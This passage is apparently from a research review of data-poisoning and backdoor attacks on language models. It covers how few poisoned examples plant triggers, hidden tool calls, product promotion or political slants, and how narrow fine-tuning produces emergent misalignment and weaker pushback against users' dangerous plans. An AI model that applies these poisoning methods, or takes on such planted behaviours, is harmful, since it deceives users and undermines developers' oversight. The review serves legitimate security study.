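Distillation may exaggerate whatever is typical of the teacher. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) describes experiments that varied how randomly the teacher chose its words. The more strictly the teacher kept to its most likely words, the more the student concentrated on the most common kinds of output and lost the rarer ones. In their main experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues had both models always pick the most likely next token. If the student could not tell which reviews had prompted an advertisement, it might give an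 advertisement a probability of about 0.7 after every review. Always picking the most likely option would then produce an advertisement nearly every time.

Two of the researchers' results count against this as a full explanation. The teacher suggested meat in only 46.8% of its summaries, so this mechanism should have made the suggestions rarer in the student, but they rose to 72.4%. The gap also persisted when they made both models choose words more randomly. It was 10.2 points with the strict method and 4.6 and 8.0 points with two random ones.

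A student model that had only been through pre-training advertised more often than one that had already learned to follow instructions. The rates were 73.4% and 66.8% on the target task, and 50.6% and 36.6% on new tasks in the broad attack. Earlier training in giving ordinary answers apparently offers some resistance.

Students can also be worse than their teachers in systems that don't write text. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied models that classify images or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often rely on shortcuts, which are features that happen to occur with the right answer in the training data. Smaller students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and a larger teacher did not reliably help, though some students got cases right that their teachers got wrong. The students' greater reliance on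 shortcuts is evidence that imitation can strengthen an unwanted pattern, but a shortcut in a classifier is rather different from a storyline in a poem.

The effect could help auditors. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of distillation to amplify a suspect model's hidden bias until it shows up in the text.

### Twelve models and a word to insert

Chaudhari and colleagues tried each narrative on one teacher model and one student model. PoisonForge covers 12 models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, but it plants something simpler than a narrative. Sun and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data for three writing tasks: composing a poem from a title, expanding a short summary of an event into a story, and writing a story around given facts. With 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, they tried to make the models mention a year, a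 bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer.

The attack on poems of about 500 words had an average success rate of 38.8% across all its versions. But 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in at least one version, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The number of parameters made little difference. Poisoned examples that contained the planted item five times worked about twice as well as those that contained it once.

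In half of the versions, the attack planted one fixed item, such as "1997" or "Guatemala". In the other half, the item could be any member of a category, which is closer to planting a narrative with no fixed words. The table shows the results when the item appeared five times in each poisoned poem.

| Category | Different items in the poisoned examples | Average number of different items in a model's answers | Share of those items that were new | Attack success rate |
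|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 1970 to 2025 | 7 | 39 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Central American countries | 2 | 5 | 52% | 59.4% |
| Birds | 3 | 12 | 75% | 51.4% |
| Male pop singers | 3 | 7 | 53% | 12.7% |

The models learned a general rule for years. After seeing seven, they used dozens of others, so a developer who found those seven and searched the answers for them would miss most of the rest. The models learned no comparable rule for singers, and mostly repeated Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes from the poisoned poems. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because years form a tidy, limited set, whereas singers' names have little in common. On this evidence, a concept is easier to plant if the model already treats its members as a group, as it presumably does with American states.

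### The effect of length and freedom

When each poisoned poem contained one fixed item once, the average success rate fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 26.0% at 500 words and 11.4% at 1,000. For the singer, it fell from 31.4% to 2.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The training loss covers every token of an answer, so a single mention of Guatemala contributes much less to it in 1,000 words than in 100.

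They checked this with one model by controlling where the item appeared in the poisoned texts. At 1,000 words, the success rate for the year was 13.2% when its position varied, 45.6% when it was always near the beginning, and 32.2% when it was always near the end. The task and length were the same in all three cases, so difficulty alone cannot explain the low figure. Success was also higher with the year always near the end than with varied positions, which suggests that a consistent position matters as well as an early one.

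The average success rate also varied by task. It was 38.8% for poems (requests averaged 3 words), 22.0% for expanded summaries (35 words) and 12.3% for stories built around given facts (56 words). A three-word title leaves nearly everything to the model, including the setting, so there is more room for planted content than when the user supplies the facts. But a fourth task, writing dialogue, had the longest requests (126 words) and a success rate of 17.1%, so the relationship between request length and success is loose, and four tasks are too few to establish it.

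The training method had the largest effect. Across three models, the average success rate was 43.1% when Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They think the poison has more influence when training can change only a few weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, which made each adjustment larger and could explain some of the gap. Full fine-tuning does not guarantee safety. Chaudhari and colleagues trained all the weights in their narrative tests, and 76% of the teacher's poems still had American settings.

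### Why a planted word is only a partial proxy for a slant

PoisonForge counts an attack as successful when a program finds the planted word, or any word from the category's list, in the answer. This makes it possible to compare hundreds of configurations consistently and with little effort. The count misses variants such as "Guatemalan", so it understates the attack's success.

A missing baseline may have the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues checked that the original models never mentioned the planted items on other tasks, but they don't report how often those models mention them in poems and stories. "Birds" is one of the fixed items, and an unpoisoned model might well put birds in a poem. A story about an event in someone's life could easily contain a year. Some of the recorded successes may therefore not be caused by the poison.

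Even a perfect count of mentions would be a poor measure of framing, because a poem that mentions Guatemala could be admiring, hostile or neither. A slanted answer might share its vocabulary with a balanced one and differ only in what it puts first and what it leaves out. The results are best read as evidence that a handful of examples can attach new content to one kind of request, with average leakage below half a percent.

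Success may not fall with length when the attack plants a slant instead of a single mention. A mention is a small part of a long text, but a slant can influence the choice of facts in every paragraph. A longer poisoned answer would then give the model more to learn from. PoisonForge did not test this.

### Ideas planted through unrelated examples

In all these attacks, the poisoned examples came from the tasks the attacker wanted to influence. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the reasoning in the training data, which is the working a model writes out before its answer, and left the questions and final answers unchanged. Ten of the 1,000 examples were poisoned chemistry problems. The resulting model recommended an invented textbook in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials, a subject absent from the training questions. In a separate test,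 poisoned chemistry problems led a model to promote a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, in 69% of its answers about online privacy. In the tests within chemistry, the planted behaviour never appeared on other topics.

Ideas were harder to plant than product names. A false claim about which molecules are aromatic, a basic concept in organic chemistry, appeared in 43% of the relevant answers. The claim that VPNs make their users completely anonymous appeared in 22%. Unlike a slant, both claims can be proved false with a reference book. The researchers think the rates were lower because the planted claims conflicted with correct information the model had learned in pre-training.

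## How many poisoned examples are needed

Sun and colleagues used 10 poisoned examples to plant words in poems for their PoisonForge benchmark, and Yan and colleagues used 520 to make a model more negative about Joe Biden. Poisoned examples made up about 1% of the training data in both experiments, so the two results don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. If the share matters, a developer can weaken an attack by adding clean data, and a contractor who can slip in only 25 examples is little threat to a training set of a million. If the number matters, those 25 examples could do as much damage in the large set as in a small one.

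### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain string of characters and to behave normally otherwise.

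The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured the damage by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably broken, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase ended above 200.

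The researchers saw the same pattern with another behaviour, a switch from English to German, which they planted by resuming the pre-training of an open model called Pythia. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text in between had little effect.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer in German when a question contained a trigger phrase, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. They fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the set and b the number of poisoned examples:

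attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

As b grows, the exponent 0.9^b shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Taken literally, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples for 80% success in a set of 1,000, and 37 in a set of 100,000. The researchers observed higher numbers and warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but the small difference between 32 and 37 matches their main finding.

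The number needed also depends on the learning rate. In sets of 1,000 examples, it took 90 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate tested and 20 at the highest.

### Why a rare phrase differs from a common topic

All of these behaviours are simple, and each depends on a phrase that ordinary users never type. Souly and colleagues describe them as a narrow subset of possible attacks and leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data. A slant on a political topic is more complex, and ordinary questions can trigger it. There is good reason to expect the poisoned share of the data to matter more for such a slant.

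Clean data directly counteracts poisoned data only where the two overlap, and no clean example contains an invented trigger phrase. Each poisoned example makes German more probable after that phrase, so the result depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Clean training still slowly weakens the behaviour, because the model uses the same weights for everything. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they shuffled the data instead, poisoned examples appeared throughout training and kept reinforcing the behaviour.

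A slant on a common topic has to compete with clean examples about that topic. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean examples and later collects 90,000 more of the same kind, and an attacker inserts 50 poisoned ones. The attacker could tie them to an invented phrase or use them to make the model lead with the delay whenever it summarises repairs to a town library. Suppose also that 1 in 200 clean examples is about such repairs, and that a fifth of those lead with the delay anyway.

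| | With 10,000 clean examples | With 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples that contain the phrase | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned share of all examples with the phrase | 100% | 100% |
| Clean examples about library repairs | 50 | 500 |
| Poisoned share of all examples about library repairs | 50% | 9% |
| Share of library examples that lead with the delay | 60% | 27% |

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A model that matched them perfectly would lead with the delay in 60% of its answers after training on the smaller set and in 27% after training on the larger one. To get back to 60%, the attacker would have to insert 500 poisoned examples instead of 50, while the attacker who used the phrase would not need any extra examples.

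Real training is more complicated than this, but Yan and colleagues' dilution test gave a similar result. As the poisoned share of the examples about Biden fell, the slant against him weakened roughly in proportion. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested planted sentiment and also found that success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the absolute number of poisoned examples.

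Souly and colleagues' design also fits this explanation. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. For every such example, they included a harmful request without the phrase, which the model was supposed to refuse. When they enlarged the training set, they added only harmless examples, which had no bearing on how the model should treat a harmful request. Examples that directly opposed a planted behaviour were much more effective at weakening it. About 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate of the German attack on GPT-3.5 below 30%.

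Poisoned examples also compete with what a model learned in pre-training, and this effect is harder to predict. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes experiments that continued the pre-training of models on text contradicting facts the models had already learned, without any trigger. In one example, a model that had correctly answered "puck" began to answer "ball". The paper reports that such changes came abruptly, and that with fully poisoned text a shift was visible after only about 100,000 tokens. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although one would expect the opposite if frequent mention in pre-training protected a fact.

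### Higher thresholds, and clean data that helps the attacker

An attack's success can depend on the number of poisoned examples, and the number needed can be large. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 training runs meant to plant hidden tool calls, which are requests to other software, in a model with 4 billion parameters. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. So a figure such as 250 documents or 50 examples applies only to the behaviour and training method tested.

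A mathematical model offers a partial explanation for why triggered attacks can succeed at such low poisoning rates. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. They calculated how strong a trigger has to be, α, when a fraction π of one class is poisoned:

α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the neuron can only weigh fixed features

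α ∝ π^(−1/4) if it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger

If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger under the first equation but only about 3 times stronger under the second. Modern networks learn features, so they are easier to attack than older theory suggested. But the required trigger strength still rises as the fraction falls, so the theoretical model does not explain why the number of poisoned examples needed should stay constant.

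More clean data can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a copy of the model Qwen3-8B write 5,000 lists of numbers while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list came from a user called Michael. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, Qwen3-8B never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none. With this larger dataset, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

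This experiment relies on signals hidden in lists of numbers, but the effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues labelled 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 as sevens and gave each a white patch. The classifier then labelled other digits as sevens 9.8% of the time when they had a patch. The rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without a patch.

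They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the planted trait, such as speaking German, from two features:

trait = a · (the task is a list of numbers) + b · (the name is Michael)

The poisoned examples always contain both the task and the name, so they determine only the sum of the task's weight, a, and the name's weight, b. Training tends to keep weights small, which in the researchers' model puts most of the sum on the task. Ordinary questions do not involve the task's lists of numbers, so the trait stays hidden. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, which pushes a towards zero. This shifts the weight to the name, so any question that mentions Michael can bring out the trait.

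Clarke and colleagues did not test slanted framing, but if their explanation applies to it, clean answers about other politicians could sharpen a slant against Biden, while balanced answers about Biden would weaken it.

### Do larger models learn faster from poison?

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models on hostile answers about Biden, which is fairly close to planting a slanted narrative. They had another model, Claude 3, write the answers and mixed 25 to 100 of them into sets of 5,000 examples, the rest of which were passages from books. After each pass through the data, a model judge rated the fine-tuned model's answers to 50 new questions for how unfavourable, specific and persuasive they were. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from −1 (strongly for Biden) to 1 (strongly against).

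Larger models generally learned more of the hostility, but the difference was modest. After five passes, the score rose by 0.04 for each unit of the logarithm of model size, or about 0.09 for a tenfold increase in size if the logarithm is natural. Without Gemma 2, the family with the opposite trend, the relationship was statistically significant after every pass. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example.

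The experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set matters, because every training set had 5,000 examples and so the two rose together. The book passages also contained few, if any, competing answers about Biden, which made the attack easier.

In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success. Across 864 configurations, the correlation was +0.05 after they controlled for the other factors, which could be due to chance. The two studies may disagree partly because Bowen and colleagues compared models within each family, while PoisonForge grouped models from different families into three size classes, where differences between families could hide a trend. In Qwen-2, the only PoisonForge family with models above 10 billion parameters, average success on poems was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters,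 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion.

In their work on poisoned reasoning, Chaudhari and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison. On balance, the evidence suggests that larger models are somewhat more vulnerable, but model family can matter more than size.

### Poisoned preferences and votes

Attackers can also poison the human preference data that developers use to train chatbots. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered 3% of a public preference dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the request ended with a trigger, which was a certain everyday question. They then trained 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the dataset. On average across the four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82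 points in Qwen-1.5-14B.

Model size again had no consistent effect. The average rise was 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model, but in Llama 2 it was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate r from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often the planted name appeared, f. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, they obtained

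log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

With natural logarithms, the paper's formula predicts that this model will mention Tesla in about 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 4.5% at 3%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the first point adds very little. For this model, that conflicts with the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

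*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with less access, a chatbot user who could only type requests and vote answers up or down. The user got Zephyr-7B, an open model, to state false financial news some of the time, such as a 9% fall in the US stock market in one day, and upvoted those answers. The researchers then trained the model on these votes and ordinary ones. A company that trained its model on user votes in this way would change it for all users, since they share the same weights.

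With 2,000 ordinary votes in the data, adding 1,000 poisoned votes raised the share of test questions on which the model favoured the false news from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary votes, the same number of poisoned votes raised it from 32% to 73%, so the extra ordinary votes weakened the attack but did not stop it. Hilel and colleagues report success rates of 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000 poisoned votes.

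The ordinary votes were on unrelated subjects and came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on, so they contained no competing answers about the stock market. The test was also easier than writing an answer, because the model only had to give the false statement a higher probability than one alternative. Success on this test does not show how often the model would make the claim on its own in a conversation.

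### The studies side by side

| Study | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | German after a trigger phrase | Over 80% |
| *SilentCall* | About 1,000 | No steady relation | Hidden tool calls | At least 90% in many runs |
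| Clarke and colleagues | 5,000 | 4.8% | German when a question mentions Michael | 72%, but 0% without clean data |
| Yan and colleagues | 520 | 1% | Negative answers about Biden | 44.5%, up from 0% |
| Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 | 0.5% to 2% | Hostile answers about Biden | Larger models generally learned more |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, narrative test | Probably 25 | Probably 0.25% | American settings in poems | 76% |
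| Sun and colleagues, PoisonForge | 10 | 1% | Planted words in poems | 38.8% on average |
| Fu and colleagues | Set as a share | 3% | Planted names after a trigger | Rise of 1 to 82 points |
| Hilel and colleagues | 1,000 votes | 9% to 33% | Favouring false news over an alternative | 73% to 85%, up from about 30% |

The rows for attacks that use a rare phrase cannot be compared with those for topics or tasks, because clean data competes with the poison in different ways. In the two Biden rows, Yan and colleagues counted negative answers, whereas Bowen and colleagues used a score that also rewards persuasiveness. The two similar rows about poems come from different methods. Chaudhari and colleagues trained all of the model's weights and used a model judge to look for a setting, while the PoisonForge figure comes from LoRA and a word search. Hilel and colleagues' percentages describe a choice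 between two statements, so they should not be compared with rates for text that a model wrote freely.

Two rows with the same behaviour, number and share could still differ because of how the researchers trained the model. In their work on auditing, Sun and colleagues trained 36 pairs of models on the same poisoned data, with a higher learning rate for one model in each pair. All 16 attacks that reached a success rate of at least 60% used the higher learning rate.

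## Why narrow data can shift answers on unrelated topics

A slant can spread beyond the subject of the training examples. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) showed this with openly political data in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They used GPT-4 to generate roughly 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, by the standards of US politics, without naming either side. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers that covered one topic and leaned one way, excluding questions that also touched on any of the other five.

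GPT-4 classified the fine-tuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and each model's score on a topic was the average. Most scores moved in the direction of the training data, even on topics it did not cover. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. The largest shifts approached 2, the full length of the scale.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved its scores for the economy and race close to −1, and its score for immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers moved the economy and race scores well to the right but hardly affected immigration. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 slanted answers into the 52,000 Alpaca examples. These made up about 2% of the data and still shifted the model substantially.

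Since GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, the models might simply have copied phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire written by people, and scored it using the test's own method. The models again moved in the expected directions. However, the paper's template for collecting answers calls for "a distinct political ideology", so the scores may partly show which side a model takes when told to take one. Neutral questions might reveal a smaller shift.

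### Slant from ordinary-looking data

Graham and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with data that looks harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on the economics answers described earlier and on sets about musical taste, food safety and workplace policy. They then tested each fine-tuned model on ten categories of question, including criminal justice, health and education. A language model scored each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For each category, the researchers calculated the average shift, or change in score from the original model.

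They define the breadth of the effect as the range of categories with a significant shift. They also measured how extreme the models' answers were on two sets of 85 prompts, one designed to draw out extreme right-wing views and the other extreme left-wing views. The table shows the average shift over the ten categories, the two extremity scores (from 0 for no extreme content to 1 for fully extreme) and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

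| Training data | Average shift | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 94.6% |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 94.1% |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 94.8% |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 94.5% |
| Right-leaning musical taste | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 95.5% |
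| Left-leaning musical taste | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 93.6% |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics data shifted answers about criminal justice by −0.32 and answers about cultural taste by −0.13. It also shifted answers about everyday subjects such as consumer preferences. Answers about hobbies and games, which served as a control, barely changed.

The balanced economics answers also moved the model slightly to the right, presumably because GPT-4.1 already leans left. Compared with the model trained on balanced answers, the right-leaning data caused a shift of −0.15 and the left-leaning data a shift of +0.25, whereas the two slants look equally strong when compared with the original model.

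Graham and colleagues repeated the test without a judge, using 159 questions with a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time. After fine-tuning on economics data, the model chose it 42% of the time if the data was right-leaning, 59% if it was balanced and 86% if it was left-leaning. These figures are averages over both orders of the options. When the right-leaning option always came first, the shift caused by the right-leaning data looked about 40% larger, because fine-tuning had also strengthened the model's preference for the first option.

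The results for musical taste are the most surprising. The right-leaning set had 100 short answers that favoured country music and mentioned no parties or policies. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers and gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties. The model had agreed most with the Greens before the training, but afterwards it agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

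The workplace set had about 50 answers on topics such as hiring and performance reviews, and these answers tended to explain individual problems as systemic ones. It shifted the model left about 90% as much as left-leaning economics did. Human-written text had a similar effect. Answers from the websites of right-leaning think tanks shifted the model by −0.07 and those from left-leaning ones by +0.11, though both were more openly political than the other sets.

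Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the tone of a wellness magazine and trained a model on them. They then tested the model with users who described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The training answers were still accurate, so their tone was enough to make the model less likely to correct a user.

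The extremity scores are weaker evidence that an ideology had spread. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics made the model more extreme in both directions, and balanced economics raised the right-wing score just as much. In a rerun with more answers per prompt, the right-wing scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 after balanced economics and 0.40 after right-leaning economics. Balanced data therefore produced more than half of the increase seen with right-leaning data. Fine-tuning on almost any small dataset can weaken a model's safety training, which probably explains much of the increase.

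Maths accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in every model except one trained on false claims about food, whose accuracy fell to 78.4%.

The replication on Gemma-3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, gave smaller and less consistent results. Left-leaning economics data shifted answers by +0.09 and right-leaning data by −0.04, but balanced data caused a larger rightward shift of −0.06. In the test without a judge, however, right-leaning data had a stronger effect than balanced data. The evidence that slant spreads in Gemma is therefore clearer for left-leaning data than for right-leaning data.

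### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

A developer can also influence a model by putting example answers in its prompt. This is called few-shot prompting, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Graham and colleagues put five training pairs in GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same style and perspective on all topics. They compared the two methods by calculating:

amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting

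On new economics questions, prompting had most of the effect of fine-tuning. The shift for the right-leaning answers was −0.21 with prompting and −0.26 with fine-tuning. For the left-leaning answers, it was +0.17 with prompting and +0.24 with fine-tuning.

Results were more uneven in the other ten categories. With left-leaning examples, prompting caused an average shift of about +0.15, compared with about +0.20 from fine-tuning. With right-leaning examples, prompting caused an average shift of about −0.01, compared with about −0.20 from fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues suggest using few-shot prompting, which takes little compute, to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. On these figures, the preview would have worked for the left-leaning data but missed nearly all of the rightward shift.

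One possible reason is that asking GPT-4.1 to adopt any definite perspective brings out its existing left-wing lean, which cancels the effect of right-leaning examples. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, because the prompt contained only five of the 200 examples, whereas the fine-tuned model trained on all of them four times.

### Slanted sets and poisoned sets

In most of these experiments, the entire training set was slanted. The attacks described earlier hid a small number of poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones, which makes it harder to change a model's answers across many topics.

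In one test, Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 neutral ones about programming and everyday tasks. The average shift from training on left-leaning economics fell by half, to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten categories. The shift from right-leaning economics fell to −0.02 and remained significant in only two. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original lean, which a rightward slant has to work against. GPT-4.1 also wrote the neutral answers, so training on them may have pulled the model back towards its old behaviour.

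Even in this test, half of the examples were slanted, far more than in the poisoning attacks. The Alpaca experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to those attacks, but it used 1,000 openly political answers. It is unclear whether a few dozen subtle examples in a large, clean set could shift answers on unrelated topics. The results are more worrying for a company that fine-tunes a model on a small set from a single source, because one author's outlook could influence every example.

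### Does the model infer a type of author?

One explanation for the spread starts from pre-training. People who hold one opinion often hold certain others, so a model can predict text better if it represents what kind of person is writing. Training on answers that favour low taxes could make the model more likely to write as the sort of person who favours them, whatever the question. In symbols:

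P(answer) = Σ P(answer | author type) · P(author type | training answers)

Suppose a model imitates two types of author with equal probability. The first favours low taxes, and defends long prison sentences 80% of the time. The second favours high taxes, and defends long prison sentences 20% of the time. The model would defend long prison sentences in half of its answers. If training on answers about tax raised the probability of the first type to 90%, that share would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, even with no training examples about prisons.

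The best evidence for this explanation comes from models trained on harmful data. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigated the cause by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many patterns called features. Several features corresponded to misaligned characters, or personas. The feature for a toxic persona controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it.

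*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results for four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously normal models, and adjusting features also returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. Training may need to present the content as answers to users before a model takes on the character.

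Researchers disagree about exactly how narrow fine-tuning data shifts answers on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning changes the model's internal representation of who is producing the data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct.

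Some of Graham and colleagues' observations fit the idea of an inferred author. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with claims about race and IQ when they were phrased in academic language, but it resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on a snobbish music professor's views gave right-leaning answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment. An inferred character could explain these combinations more easily than a simple shift along a left–right scale could. But the researchers based these observations on selected answers and didn't look for persona features inside their models.

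Another of their results doesn't fit. They asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork or stirring clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model chose the "right-coded" direction 47% of the time, compared with 54–55% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 39–42% after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. A conservative economist has no obvious reason to prefer turning right to turning left, so at least some of the difference probably comes from associations between words.

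### Neurons that political topics share

Topics might also be linked because a model uses the same internal parts to answer questions about them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They used the questions and answers that Chen and colleagues had created to fine-tune a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model on each of the six topics. They then compared the activity of each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, in the two versions:

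difference = √(average over tokens of (activity in the right-leaning version − activity in the left-leaning version)²)

Neurons with a large difference on all six topics counted as general political neurons and made up about 4.35% of the total. Those with a large difference on only some topics counted as topic-specific and made up about 0.65%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the general and topic-specific neurons affect a model's answers by copying the neurons' activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it generated answers. Copying activity from the general neurons moved answers on all the topics to the right, while copying it from the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic. The pattern held in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

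The researchers then fine-tuned the models on right-leaning answers again, this time keeping the weights of the general neurons fixed. They report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, this figure appears to be the absolute fall in their average measure of spread, from about 0.63 to 0.42, a relative reduction of roughly a third. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the average spread. The general neurons therefore explain part of the effect, but about two thirds of the spread remained when their weights were fixed.

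This work also does not explain why the topics share neurons. If the model represents types of author, general political neurons could be part of that representation, so the two explanations are compatible.

### Associations in pre-training text

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens whatever the model learned to associate with the new data during pre-training. Terry (2026) tested this in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 answers that named a team from the American South as the model's favourite, and another on 98 answers that named a team from a coastal state. Terry predicted that the Southern version would become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal.

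The models then rated their support for positions such as gay marriage and gun rights from 0 to 9. Both models' ratings differed noticeably from the original model's, but in similar ways. Both rated the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one, higher than the original did. They sometimes rated gay marriage at 1, whereas the original almost always chose 9.

When Terry asked the models for reasons, their answers were often contradictory or incoherent. One model's reason for its rating of abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the models may have learned to state opinions, which the original model tended to avoid, or that fine-tuning may have made their answers more random. Either way, the change would have little to do with sport.

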